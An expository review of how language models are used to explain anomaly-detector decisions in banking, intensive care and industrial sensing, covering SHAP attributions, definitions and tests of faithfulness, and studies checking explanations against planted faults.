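# Language models as explainers of anomaly detection: faithfulness, prompts and expert knowledge

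## How language models came to explain anomalies

Anomaly detection is the search for records that differ from what someone expects, such as a payment unlike a customer's other payments, declining kidney function in a patient who was recovering, or a scratch on a part that should be smooth. A detector, which may be a hand-written rule or a trained model, gives each record a score. Someone sets a threshold, and every record that scores above it goes to a person who must decide what to do. Increasingly, a large language model also writes that person a few sentences on why the detector flagged the record.

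### Scores, thresholds and scarce labels

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore bank OCBC detects money mules, customers whose accounts take in stolen money and send it on. The bank's detector, a model made of many small decision trees, uses 280 features of each customer, such as the number of different people who paid in over the last 90 days, to estimate the probability that the customer is a mule. It scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, of which the analysts can investigate about 100. At the bank's threshold of 0.8, roughly one in five of the known mules in the test data scored too low to be reviewed. A lower threshold would catch more mules but give the analysts more cases than they could investigate.

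Mules are rare, so even a small error rate on the large honest majority produces a long queue of false alarms. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from bookkeeping, where standard audit rules caught all 50 anomalous entries in a simulated set of 5,000 but also flagged 942 ordinary ones.

Labels are scarce as well. Nobody knows which customers are mules until the police or an investigator has looked, so OCBC built its training set around 2,176 labelled records from police seizure orders and cases its own investigators had reviewed. Police orders can arrive late, analysts disagree about borderline cases, and a mule nobody has caught appears in the data as an honest customer. Kadir and colleagues had no labels for their real ledger and used the outputs of audit rules instead. According to *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), the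 definition of fraud can also vary greatly between institutions, products and regions.

Intensive care has the same structure, but with less time to respond. A bedside monitor compares heart rate, oxygen or blood pressure with fixed limits and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses one. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replayed patients' records hour by hour and found that a threshold rule for organ dysfunction caught 84.6% of events but raised 45.3 alerts for each one it caught. Silencing repeat alerts for twelve hours reduced this to 5.9, but also reduced the share of events caught to 69.7%.

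An anomaly score above a threshold gives the person who receives it little information about how to respond. An OCBC analyst has to decide whether to open a full investigation, and a score of 0.93 doesn't show where to start. A doctor needs to know whether an alarm marks a new problem or one the team is already treating, and Yang and colleagues count this missing context among the main failings of bedside alarms. Sometimes the right response depends entirely on the cause. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, works with industrial sensors, where the same odd reading may mean that the level in a tank changed, that the gauge is failing, or that software garbled the value before displaying it. Banks also have a legal reason to want explanations, since Zhang and colleagues note that US and EU regulators increasingly want them to show how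 a model's output informs a decision.

### SHAP values

Feature attribution is an older remedy: a number for each input feature that states how much it moved the detector's score for one case. The kind that banks use most, SHAP values, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between this case's score and a baseline, which is the score one would expect before knowing any of the case's features. The SHAP values always add up to that gap:

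$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score of case $x$, $\phi_0$ is the baseline, $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, and $M$ is the number of features.

Each feature's share is the average amount it adds to the score when the features are revealed one at a time, in every possible order. In a hypothetical example, a detector has two features and a baseline score of 0.05. The expected score rises to 0.15 if we know only that an account is new, to 0.25 if we know only that money leaves on the day it arrives, and to 0.85 if we know both. The newness of the account therefore adds 0.10 if revealed first and 0.60 if revealed second, an average of 0.35. Same-day forwarding adds 0.20 if revealed first and 0.70 if revealed second, an average of 0.45. These averages are the SHAP values, and they sum to 0.80, the difference between 0.05 and 0.85.

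Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division satisfies three modest conditions. The shares of credit must add up, a feature missing from the case must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

SHAP values are unique only once someone has decided what it means not to know a feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two common choices. An engineer can replace the unknown feature with values from a reference set of other cases, or can average only over cases that match on the features already known. The two choices are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and OCBC's 7-day, 30-day and 90-day versions of the same ratio plainly are not. SHAP values also describe only the detector, so a large value for the "new account" feature does not show whether new accounts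 lead to fraud.

OCBC first showed its analysts SHAP values as charts beside the score. The analysts found the charts slow to read because a label like `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum` makes sense only to someone who knows how the engineers built the feature. The bank then gave the same SHAP values to a language model and asked for plain sentences.

### Who decides and who explains

Language models do several jobs in anomaly detection, including putting attributions into words. Ren, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection*, surveyed work up to February 2025 and sorted it by the role of the foundation model, meaning any large model pretrained on broad data, including language models. As an encoder, the model turns each record into a list of numbers, which a separate classifier uses to detect anomalies. As a detector, it takes the record itself as input, often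 rewritten as text in a prompt, and outputs whether something is wrong. As an interpreter, it generates an explanation of an anomaly's causes for a human reader. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had divided much the same literature into detection and generation, and placed explanation under generation, alongside creating extra training data.

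For anyone judging an explanation, these roles matter less than whether the model that wrote it also made the decision. Ren and colleagues draw a similar distinction between interpreters that also detect anomalies and interpreters that only verify a finding. Their classification is loose, though, since their summary table lists LLMAD, a system for time series, as a detector, while their text places it among the interpreters.

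In one arrangement a separate detector decides, and a language model, the explainer, puts the decision into words. The explainer works from an evidence record, which is whatever the engineers pass along about the decision: a score, the rules that fired, the feature attributions. OCBC's prompt, condensed and with invented figures, looks like this:

```
Task:     explain in plain language why this customer has this risk score
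Decision: score 0.97, higher than 99% of cases
Evidence: (two of ten features)
  people who paid in, last 180 days   97   median 6     SHAP +0.82
  days since newest account opened    12   median 900   SHAP +0.41
Reply:    JSON list of red flags, each with a reason and its features
```

The explainer receives neither the transactions nor the 270 features outside the top ten, so it cannot supply anything important that the record omits. Klymenko enforces the division of labour between detector and language model more strictly than OCBC does. In Klymenko's system, the detectors choose the cause, the language model writes two or three sentences, and a program discards any reply that names another cause or contains a number that is not in the record.

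In the other arrangement the language model both decides and explains. Kadir and colleagues used a prompt of this kind for ledger entries, again condensed here and with invented figures:

```
Task:     decide whether this ledger entry is anomalous, and explain
Look for: extreme amounts, large round numbers, unusual users,
          odd payment periods, entries that make no business sense
Dataset:  median amount 310, 99th percentile 48,000
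Entry:    date, user, accounts, amount 50,000, memo text
Reply:    {"anomaly": 0 or 1, "explanation": "..."}
```

This prompt contains no record of how the decision was made, because no decision exists until the model replies. The model's reply gives a self-explanation, which is a language model's account of its own decision. A language model writes from left to right, and in this format the explanation comes after the verdict, so it cannot have influenced the verdict. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) uses the opposite order. Its model lists the risk signals and trust signals in a purchase before it gives a verdict, so the listed signals could have influenced the verdict.

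Real systems mix the two arrangements. The full version of the prompt above also includes the result of an Isolation Forest, a standard algorithm that scores records by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. The language model can follow or reject this hint. When its explanation then cites a large round number, the model may have flagged the record because of the hint instead. In Yang and colleagues' ICUGuardian, language models raise and justify the alerts, but they can use calculators for standard clinical scores, and a fixed program suppresses repeat alerts.

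*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) distinguishes itself from its closest predecessor, which tested self-explanations, by having a language model narrate the output of a separate attribution method. A finding about one arrangement does not necessarily hold for the other.

### Five qualities of an explanation

Suppose OCBC's detector flags a 71-year-old customer with five accounts, and nearly all of her score comes from her age and the number of accounts. This is plausible because those two features have the largest average attributions in the bank's detector. Suppose also that she really is a money mule, but the evidence for it is that money leaves her accounts within hours of arriving, which barely affected her score.

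*Faithfulness* is how well the text matches what the detector based its decision on. A text that names her age and her five accounts is faithful, even if it looks odd. *Correctness* is how well the text matches the true cause of the anomaly, whatever the detector used. A text that names the rapid forwarding of money is therefore correct but, in this case, unfaithful. *Plausibility* is how convincing the text is to a reader. Here the unfaithful text would be far more plausible, because investigators expect a mule to forward money rapidly.

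*Completeness* is the share of contributing factors that the text mentions. A text that gives her age but leaves out the five accounts covers one of two. *Stability* is how little the explanation changes when someone asks again about the same case or rewords the prompt. The explanation is unstable if one run gives her age as the reason and the next, on identical data, gives foreign transfers.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should keep faithfulness and plausibility strictly apart. In their view, human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, because people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, and anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They thought an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful might be the worst kind, and gave the example of a judge who takes a program's stated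 reasons for predicting reoffending as its real ones. They also doubted that any explanation could be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and called for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

In working systems too, an explanation can be faithful to the detector but incorrect. When Klymenko's detectors picked the wrong cause, every explanation that passed the checks repeated it, as the rules required.

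Papers use the word "faithfulness" in several of these senses, so a reader has to check which one each paper measured. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a text is fully faithful when the rank, sign and value it gives for each feature match the SHAP table. This measures agreement with the evidence record but doesn't show whether the table itself captured the decision. Klymenko's rating uses a similar standard, faithfulness to the detectors' decision and its evidence. *NLLog* (2026), which covers computer logs, applies the word to the attributions, which it tests by deleting the top-ranked sentences from the detector's input and recording how far the anomaly score falls. In work on hallucination, the word often means agreement between a model's output and what the user gave it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025)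 warns that many researchers confuse this with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning.

Related terms can also mislead. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses "correctness" for faithfulness to the model and "coherence" for plausibility. When OCBC had evaluators grade its explanations for "completeness", they looked for the signals an analyst would expect, especially unusually high feature values, though these need not come from the features that moved the score. What evaluators choose to measure can change the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) attributes the gap between two measures of faithfulness to their measuring different things, and rules out measurement error.

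### The diagnosis of 2025

At the end of their discussion of interpreters, Ren and colleagues say the explanations still fall short because good prompts are hard to write and require knowledge that only domain experts have. They conclude that improving the data at an acceptable labelling cost remains a core challenge. Later in the survey, they add that the models that write the explanations are themselves opaque. A hospital or bank may thus receive a readable account of an anomaly from a system whose workings nobody can understand. Ren and colleagues consider this most serious in healthcare and finance, where the reasoning behind an anomaly matters as much as the detection.

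They offer this as a judgement, with no experiment behind it, and its parts lead to different advice. If prompts are the main problem, an expert who spends an afternoon improving the wording should get noticeably better explanations. If labels are the main problem, a bank would do better to pay investigators to write up past cases for the model to learn from. If opacity is the main problem, neither will help much where the language model makes the decision itself, and a better prompt might only make the text more convincing. Opacity should matter less in a system like OCBC's, where the attributions come from outside the language model and anyone can compare the text with them.

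A language model's diagnosis of an anomaly is best read as a set of claims to test. Researchers have tested these claims by planting anomalies with known causes, comparing the model's explanations with attributions, altering inputs, rewording prompts and asking experts to grade the explanations.

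## What a faithful explanation would have to match

To test an explanation, a researcher needs something to compare it with. Three steps lead from an event to the text an analyst reads. The detector makes a decision about the event, software turns that decision into an evidence record, and a language model turns the record into text. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other two work.

Suppose a detector flags a bank customer because she paid many new people in one week and her money left soon after it arrived. In fact, she has sold a flat and is paying builders. If the record lists those two features and the explanation repeats them, it is faithful but incorrect. A better language model would not fix this, because the error comes from the detector.

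Suppose she really is a money mule and the detector flagged her for good reasons, but the engineers calculated the attributions on last month's version of the detector, which relied mostly on account age. The text then matches the record but gives the wrong reason for the flag, and comparing the two would reveal no error. Or the record may be right, but the language model may cite a large nighttime transfer only because that sounds like fraud.

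Faithfulness depends on the record and the text, but correctness also depends on the detector, so a test that confuses the two can penalise the wrong part of the system. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) scored feature attributions against labelled causes, such as a failing temperature sensor that drove up the airflow in a building's ventilation. If the detector had detected that fault through another measurement, faithful attributions would have counted as errors. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly advise against using human labels in faithfulness tests, because a good method should explain a model's wrong decisions as well as its right ones.

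A self-explanation has no such record, so a tester can only change the input and observe the effect on the verdict and the explanation.

### A worked transaction

A hypothetical fraud detector scores each payment in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the payment is fraudulent. It starts from a baseline for the average customer and adds a contribution for each feature.

| | Log-odds | Effect on the odds |
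|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 | start at about 1 to 20 |
| Burst of new payees | +2.4 | × 11 |
| Money passing straight through | +1.6 | × 5 |
| Young account | +0.9 | × 2.5 |
| Night activity | +0.2 | × 1.2 |
| Transfer size | −0.3 | × 0.74 |
| Total | 1.8 | end at about 6 to 1 |

The total corresponds to a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.8}} \approx 0.86$$

Because this detector only adds up contributions, these contributions are also its SHAP values on the log-odds scale, and we know exactly what determined its decision.

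Suppose the explainer writes that the bank flagged "a large transfer at night". An investigator would probably believe it, even though night activity barely affected the score and the size of the transfer lowered it. If we set both contributions to zero, the probability rises slightly, from 0.86 to 0.87.

A text that names the new payees, the money passing through and the young account does much better. Ignoring signs, the five contributions add up to 5.4, and these three make up 4.9 of that, or about 91%. Without them the probability would be 4%. (The signs have to go because the contributions partly cancel. Against the net total of 4.8, the same three factors would cover 102%.)

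An explanation can name those three factors, and so still cover 91%, but get a direction wrong, for example by stating that the young account counted in the customer's favour. If account age really had subtracted 0.9, the total would be zero and the probability 0.50, and a bank with a threshold of 0.8 would not have flagged the payment. A tester therefore has to check direction separately from coverage.

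### Why the case and the verdict are not enough

A hypothetical detector B has the same baseline as the detector above (A) and adds 4.0 for a young account, 0.8 for night activity and nothing for anything else. B also gives this payment a score of 1.8, but for different reasons than A.

An explainer that receives only the payment and the score receives the same input in both cases. It must therefore write the same text for both, or, if it samples its words at random, draw from the same range of texts. No text gives the main reasons of both detectors correctly, so

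$$P(\text{faithful to A}) + P(\text{faithful to B}) \le 1$$

For at least one of the detectors, the explainer is right no more than half the time. This is true of any language model, however capable, because its input lacks the information it needs. Listing every suspicious feature doesn't help either, since the list would include reasons that A or B never used. An explainer that knows what fraud detectors usually rely on can still only guess at this detector's reasons, though it may often guess well.

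Pairs like A and B are easy to produce by accident. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models on the same data with different random seeds and found that the ranking of features by SHAP values was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings, income can rank first about half the time and the debt ratio the other half.

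Caraker and colleagues also proved that no ranking of correlated features can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature without ties, all at once. If one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio, a fixed ranking must be wrong about one of them. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more models and reporting ties. This is sensible for finding out which features matter in general, and their results concern average importance over a dataset. It is less useful to an analyst with one flagged customer, because the averaged values describe a group of models and only one of them made the decision.

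### SHAP values as a reference

A careful language model could explain detectors A and B differently if it were shown their evidence records, because the two records would differ. But its explanations can only be as faithful as those records, which are usually lists of SHAP values.

SHAP values depend on the baseline. If the bank compares the customer in the worked transaction only with other customers who have new accounts, and those customers are otherwise average, the 0.9 for account age moves into the baseline, which rises to −2.1. The total is still 1.8, but account age is no longer among the reasons. Both calculations are right, but the original explains why she scored higher than customers in general, while the new one explains why she scored higher than other new customers. An analyst who doesn't know which baseline the bank used could easily misread the text.

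The choice matters just as much in real detectors. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) studied a system that forecasts a home's electricity use and raises an alarm when the forecast is far off. For one alarm, they calculated SHAP values against a random set of past records, and date features such as the month ranked highest. When they instead used past records similar to the alarm, energy consumption and the weather ranked highest. They prefer the similar records, which made the attributions about 38% less variable on average. Lower variability doesn't show that the attributions became more faithful, since a method that gave every anomaly the same attributions would have no variability.

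*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of the Shapley value on fraud, credit and other risk data. The definitions differ only in how they fill in the features that the calculation treats as unknown, and none was best on every measure. Replacing unknown features with zeros worked best when the researchers removed the top-ranked features first and measured how quickly the model became uncertain. When they added features back instead, filling in the unknown features from cases with a particular model output worked best.

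Correlated features cause a related problem. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a toy model whose output is simply its first feature, $f = x_1$, while a second feature, which the model never uses, has correlation $\rho$ with it. Ideally the unused feature would get no credit. Of the two ways to handle unknown features that Sarpong and Commey describe, replacing them with values from other cases (the marginal approach) gives it none. Averaging only over matching cases (the conditional approach) does give it credit, because knowing $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$. If both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its SHAP value is

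$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho x_2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2$$

The left-hand bracket is what $x_2$ adds when its value is known first, and the right-hand bracket is what it adds when $x_1$ is already known. When the two features have a correlation of 0.99 and equal values, $x_2$ gets almost half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argued that the right approach depends on whether one wants to describe the model or the data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal approach for explaining a model, which makes it the natural choice for faithfulness. However, this approach fills in correlated features independently, which creates cases unlike any in the training data, such as an account opened yesterday with six months of payments. The SHAP values then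 depend partly on how the detector behaves on cases unlike those it was trained on. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) acknowledges that these cases are unrealistic but considers the marginal approach useful for finding errors in a model, since it can show whether the model uses weight or body mass index.

Correlated features also seem to make attributions less accurate in practice. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared SHAP's ranking of features with a ranking by the model's sensitivity to them, across many models of nearly equal quality. The average rank correlation was 0.63 for Californian house prices but only 0.29 for wine quality, where the inputs are eleven correlated chemical measurements.

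A different problem arises when a gap between a forecast and an observation triggers the alarm, as in the electricity example. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, proved that SHAP values then explain the forecast but not the gap. The gap is $f(x) - y$, where $f(x)$ is the forecast and $y$ the observed value. Each step of the Shapley calculation subtracts one average gap from another, and $y$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Two buildings with identical inputs therefore get identical SHAP values, even if one uses twice the forecast amount of energy and the other uses half. Idé and Abe instead propose measuring how far each input would have to move to make the observation look as normal as possible. The problem doesn't affect detectors like OCBC's, which calculate a score from the features alone.

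Finally, SHAP can only assign values to features that someone has defined. Money launderers often split a sum among many accounts and pass it on in several steps. Na, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* that SHAP values cannot capture such a sequence. An engineer can add a feature that summarises part of it, such as the share of money that leaves within a day, but that feature's SHAP value won't show the route the money took. Their own explanations follow a path through expert-defined types of fraud and their warning signs. However, their system chooses the path that most resembles the transaction and related news, without checking how much the path affected the detector's score. The explanation may be easier for an investigator to use, but there is little reason to think it is more faithful.

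### Detectors with readable reasons

Another option is to use a detector whose calculation people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or the additive detector in the worked transaction. The record is then a copy of the calculation itself, which removes most of the difficulties with SHAP values. The language model can still misreport the record, but a program can check for that.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone must verify. Their example is attention weights, which some neural networks assign to the words they process. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations until experiments raised doubts about whether they reflected the model's reasoning. The claim is much safer for a short rule, but a rule that uses another model's output, such as a "customer risk level", is only as readable as that model.

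### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests of faithfulness that researchers were using in 2020. They set these out without endorsing them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same predictions. The argument about detectors A and B is consistent with this, because they agree on a single payment but would disagree on many others. The assumption does conflict with that argument when two detectors agree on every case they will ever receive, for instance because one uses income in pounds and the other uses a tax band that always changes with it. An auditor would probably want different explanations of those two detectors, but under the model assumption a method that gave them would be unfaithful.

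The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Testers rely on it when they change an input slightly and check whether the explanation stays much the same.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. It underlies tests that delete the features an explanation names and check whether the decision changes. It holds for the worked transaction, but it fails for many detectors. Imagine one that adds 0.85 to its score if it finds either a burst of new payees or money passing straight through, and 0.10 if the account is young. A payment with all three scores 0.95. One text names only the new payees, and another names only the young account:

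- Keep only the feature that the text names. The score is 0.85 with the new payees and 0.10 with the young account, so the text about new payees looks more faithful.
- Delete the feature that the text names. The score stays at 0.95 without the new payees, because the money passing through is enough, and falls to 0.85 without the young account. Now the text about the young account looks more faithful.

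These are simple versions of two standard measures, *sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness*. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can disagree with a third, *infidelity*, which measures how well attributions predict changes in the score. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever applies it must decide what the explanation claims and which comparisons bear on that claim. The setting can help with that decision. For example, US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, so a test for those notices should at least check whether the stated reasons were the main ones.

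### Whether anyone can test a self-explanation

The discussion so far assumes that a detector always gives the same score for the same input, but language models often don't. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of faithfulness are therefore unsuitable for self-explanations, and that each of the three assumptions fails.

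They hold that nondeterminism undermines the model assumption, since one model can give different verdicts and explanations for the same input. But the probability of a verdict can still depend on the input in a regular way, and a tester can measure it. Suppose a language model flags the worked transaction in 86% of runs, and in 35% of runs when the tester removes the burst of new payees, as the worked detector's probabilities would suggest. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the tester could easily detect an effect of 50 points. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Removing night activity would lower the rate by less than 3 points, and the tester would need roughly 1,500 runs of each version for the difference to reach two standard errors.

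Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, showed how randomness in a language model's output affects Shapley values, using a model that suggests a disease from a list of symptoms. The calculation uses the model's output for each group of symptoms several times. If the model generates a new reply each time, the values may no longer add up to the difference between the full output and the baseline. Storing and reusing one reply per group ensures that they do, and with ten symptoms it reduces the number of calls from 10,240 to 1,024, but it makes the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several replies makes the values steadier but doesn't guarantee that they add up to that difference.

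The objection still partly holds, because repeated runs show what a model tends to do, but an analyst reads the explanation from one run. If the model usually flags a customer for her new payees and occasionally for her age, the analyst can't tell from the average which reason applied this time.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. This is a serious problem for tests that delete a feature and attribute the whole change in the answer to that feature. As a control, the tester can also reword the input without changing its facts, and count only the effect of deletion beyond the effect of rewording. If the verdict did depend on a comma, an explanation that cites the customer's new payees is unfaithful, and a test should detect that.

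Their argument about deletion tests is less consistent. They call these tests unsuitable because a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Yet they also write that an unchanged verdict after masking the features an explanation names can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, which is what the test is meant to detect. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a second feature may be enough on its own to produce it, as in the detector with new payees and money passing through. Their warning about unnatural inputs is better founded, since a language model may refuse to judge a payment with no amount. Replacing the amount with an ordinary one would avoid some of these refusals.

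The paper's other main argument is that language models have no access to the process that produced their answers. That is a reason to expect unfaithful self-explanations, but it doesn't show that testers would fail to detect them. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether self-explanations help people to act well. They also accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on measuring faithfulness. Their case is strongest as advice to run each faithfulness test many times, measure the effect of wording separately, and check that altered inputs still look natural.

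## Tests on anomalies whose cause is known

A researcher who plants a fault knows what caused the alarm and can check an explanation against that cause. An annotated defect, such as a crack marked in a photograph, allows the same check. Both tests measure correctness, but they can measure faithfulness only if the researcher also knows how the detector reached its decision. Klymenko's study of industrial sensors is useful because its detectors follow readable rules, so a researcher can compare an explanation with the planted cause and, separately, with the detector's decision.

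### Planted faults in sensor readings

Klymenko simulated the level of a tank and the temperature of a heated vessel and injected thirteen types of event into the readings, including pump-driven changes in level, drifting sensors and old readings sent again. The study uses 20 detected events of each type, for a total of 260 incidents. In 60 of them the process itself changed, in 100 the instrument was failing, and in 100 something corrupted the data on its way to the software.

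The detectors choose one of these three causes or return "undetermined". The language model then receives the decision, the evidence behind it and a list of eight permitted next checks, two for each possible decision. It replies with the cause, a short explanation and one check for the operator to carry out. Before the operator sees the reply, a program applies six rules:

| Rule | What the reply must satisfy |
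|---|---|
| Format | It is one JSON object with the three required fields |
| Cause | It names the cause that the detectors chose |
| Numbers | Every number in the explanation occurs in the record, allowing for rounding |
| Next check | The recommended check is on the list for that cause |
| No contradiction | No sentence asserts a different cause, according to a list of phrases |
| Length | The explanation has at most 80 words |

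The number rule allows a recorded value of 7.43 to be written as "7.4" or "7" but not "7.5". If a reply breaks any rule, or if the model's server fails, the operator gets a fixed template filled in from the record. The template satisfies all six rules by design, so the operator always sees the cause the detectors identified, even if someone later installs a worse model.

Klymenko ran four open models on a single graphics card, and ran one of them through two different software frameworks, which gave 1,300 replies. Of these, 1,296 passed. The four failures all came from Mistral, which left off a closing brace. The models had the rules in their prompt, so the pass rate mainly shows that they could follow simple instructions. They differed much more in how much of the evidence they used:

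| Model | Accepted texts that quote a measurement | Median response time | Correct cause from the evidence | Correct cause from raw readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 14% | 0.23 s | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15% | 0.47 s | 59% | 38% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 45% | 0.61 s | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 65% | 14.7 s | 52% | 41% |

The last two columns come from a separate experiment, described below, in which the models had to find the cause themselves.

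### What the six rules miss

Klymenko rated 50 texts that had passed the rules, ten from each run, and judged 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence. All four unfaithful texts came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Three described growing noise as a bias, which is a constant offset in the readings, and the fourth called an abrupt step "bias or drift". These texts passed because the program checks only the cause, not the mechanism, and noise, bias and drift are all instrument faults.

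Some of the 46 texts were faithful mainly because they contained so little. Eight of Llama's ten texts restated the definition of the cause and used none of the evidence. An operator who already knows what "instrument fault" means would learn nothing from them.

Klymenko also noted ten texts with lesser problems but didn't count them as unfaithful. Seven named one kind of data corruption where the evidence listed three alternatives, and one described an undetermined case as a sensor issue. The other two said a value had been stuck for 40 seconds, but 40 seconds was the time between the first alarm and the decision. The detectors normally wait that long whatever the fault, so these texts presented a software setting as a measurement. Both texts passed the number rule because 40 does occur in the record.

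The same loophole would matter in a bank. If a record states that 97 people paid into a customer's account and that the median customer has 6 payers, the number rule would accept a text that swaps the two numbers. A stricter program could store each number with its role and let the model refer only to the pair, but the text becomes more like a template as the program controls more of it.

A rater who failed all ten of these texts would have passed 36 of the 50 (72%), whereas Klymenko passed 46 (92%). Klymenko was the only rater and had also built the system, so nobody knows what standard another engineer would have applied. No operators rated the texts for usefulness.

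### Asking the models for the cause

In Klymenko's system, the detectors alone decide the cause of an incident. To test whether this wastes the language models' abilities, Klymenko gave the same four models the detectors' evidence without the verdict and asked them for the cause. The models were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. Given only the 21 to 80 readings around the event, the models were right in 5% to 41%.

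When the models had the evidence, the largest did about as well as the smallest. They had the most trouble with corrupted data, identifying between 20 and 57 of the 100 incidents, while the detectors identified all 100. One evidence line showed values that were missing, out of range or at a boundary. In this system, such values indicate a fault in the data path, but the models more often named the instrument as the cause.

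The comparison favours the detectors in some ways. Klymenko developed them on events from the same simulator, and they apply knowledge that the evidence lines only summarise, such as how fast the tank can fill. The four models are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Klymenko tested them with one set of prompts. The results are a good reason not to let a small local model overrule a well-designed detector, but they don't show what a stronger model could do with fuller information.

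In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on a harder task. They caused failures in a real storage cluster by disconnecting disks, cutting off or degrading servers' network connections and killing storage software. They made 215 recordings, each with 171 measurements a minute over 18 hours, including 83 without any failure. They then asked five language models, including versions of Claude and Grok, whether something had failed, and if so what, where and when.

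Most of the models reported an anomaly in almost every recording. Claude was the best at naming the type of failure, with a score of 0.23 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. No model named an affected component in more than 4% of cases. Telling the models that there was an anomaly and which components it affected improved their scores for the type of failure by less than five points. Each model had to interpret an 18-hour recording in a single call, without tools to search it, so an agent that could investigate step by step might do much better.

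### Faithful texts about wrong decisions

In 26 of Klymenko's 260 incidents, the detectors' decision differed from the planted cause. All four of Mistral's rejected replies concerned undetermined decisions, so at least four of the 26 were "undetermined". In the rest, at most 22, the detectors identified a wrong cause, and the accepted texts repeated it.

Even an explanation faithful to the decision and its evidence could then lead an operator to adjust a pump when a technician should have recalibrated a gauge.

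Most of the errors follow from what a single sensor can measure. The companion paper, Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, describes a reading $y_t$ at time $t$ as

$$y_t = x_t + b_t + n_t$$

where $x_t$ is the true level, $b_t$ is the sensor's bias and $n_t$ is noise. Suppose the reading begins to rise by 0.05 units a second. The tank may be filling at that rate, or its level may be constant while the sensor's bias grows at that rate. Both produce exactly the same distribution of readings, so no method that sees only the readings can separate them better than chance. (A drift faster than the tank could possibly fill would give itself away.)

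The detectors' results are consistent with this argument. In the full benchmark, they attributed 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the instrument, called 176 process changes and called 28 undetermined. In the explanation study, 20 of the 26 wrong decisions concerned instrument faults. The sample also contained 20 sensor drifts, so the two groups probably overlap almost entirely.

A second sensor can supply the information missing from the readings. When Klymenko added one that measured how fast the true level was changing, the detectors correctly attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts.

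The experiment without the verdict suggests that the rules rarely kept the language models from correcting the detectors, even though a reply that named a different cause would have failed. Llama and the larger Qwen each found the true cause in only 1 of the 26 incidents. In the other 25, the evidence itself pointed to the wrong answer, and both models gave the same answer as the detectors. The figure of 25 comes from taking each model's overall agreement with the detectors, which Klymenko reports, and subtracting the cases in which the model and the detectors were both right.

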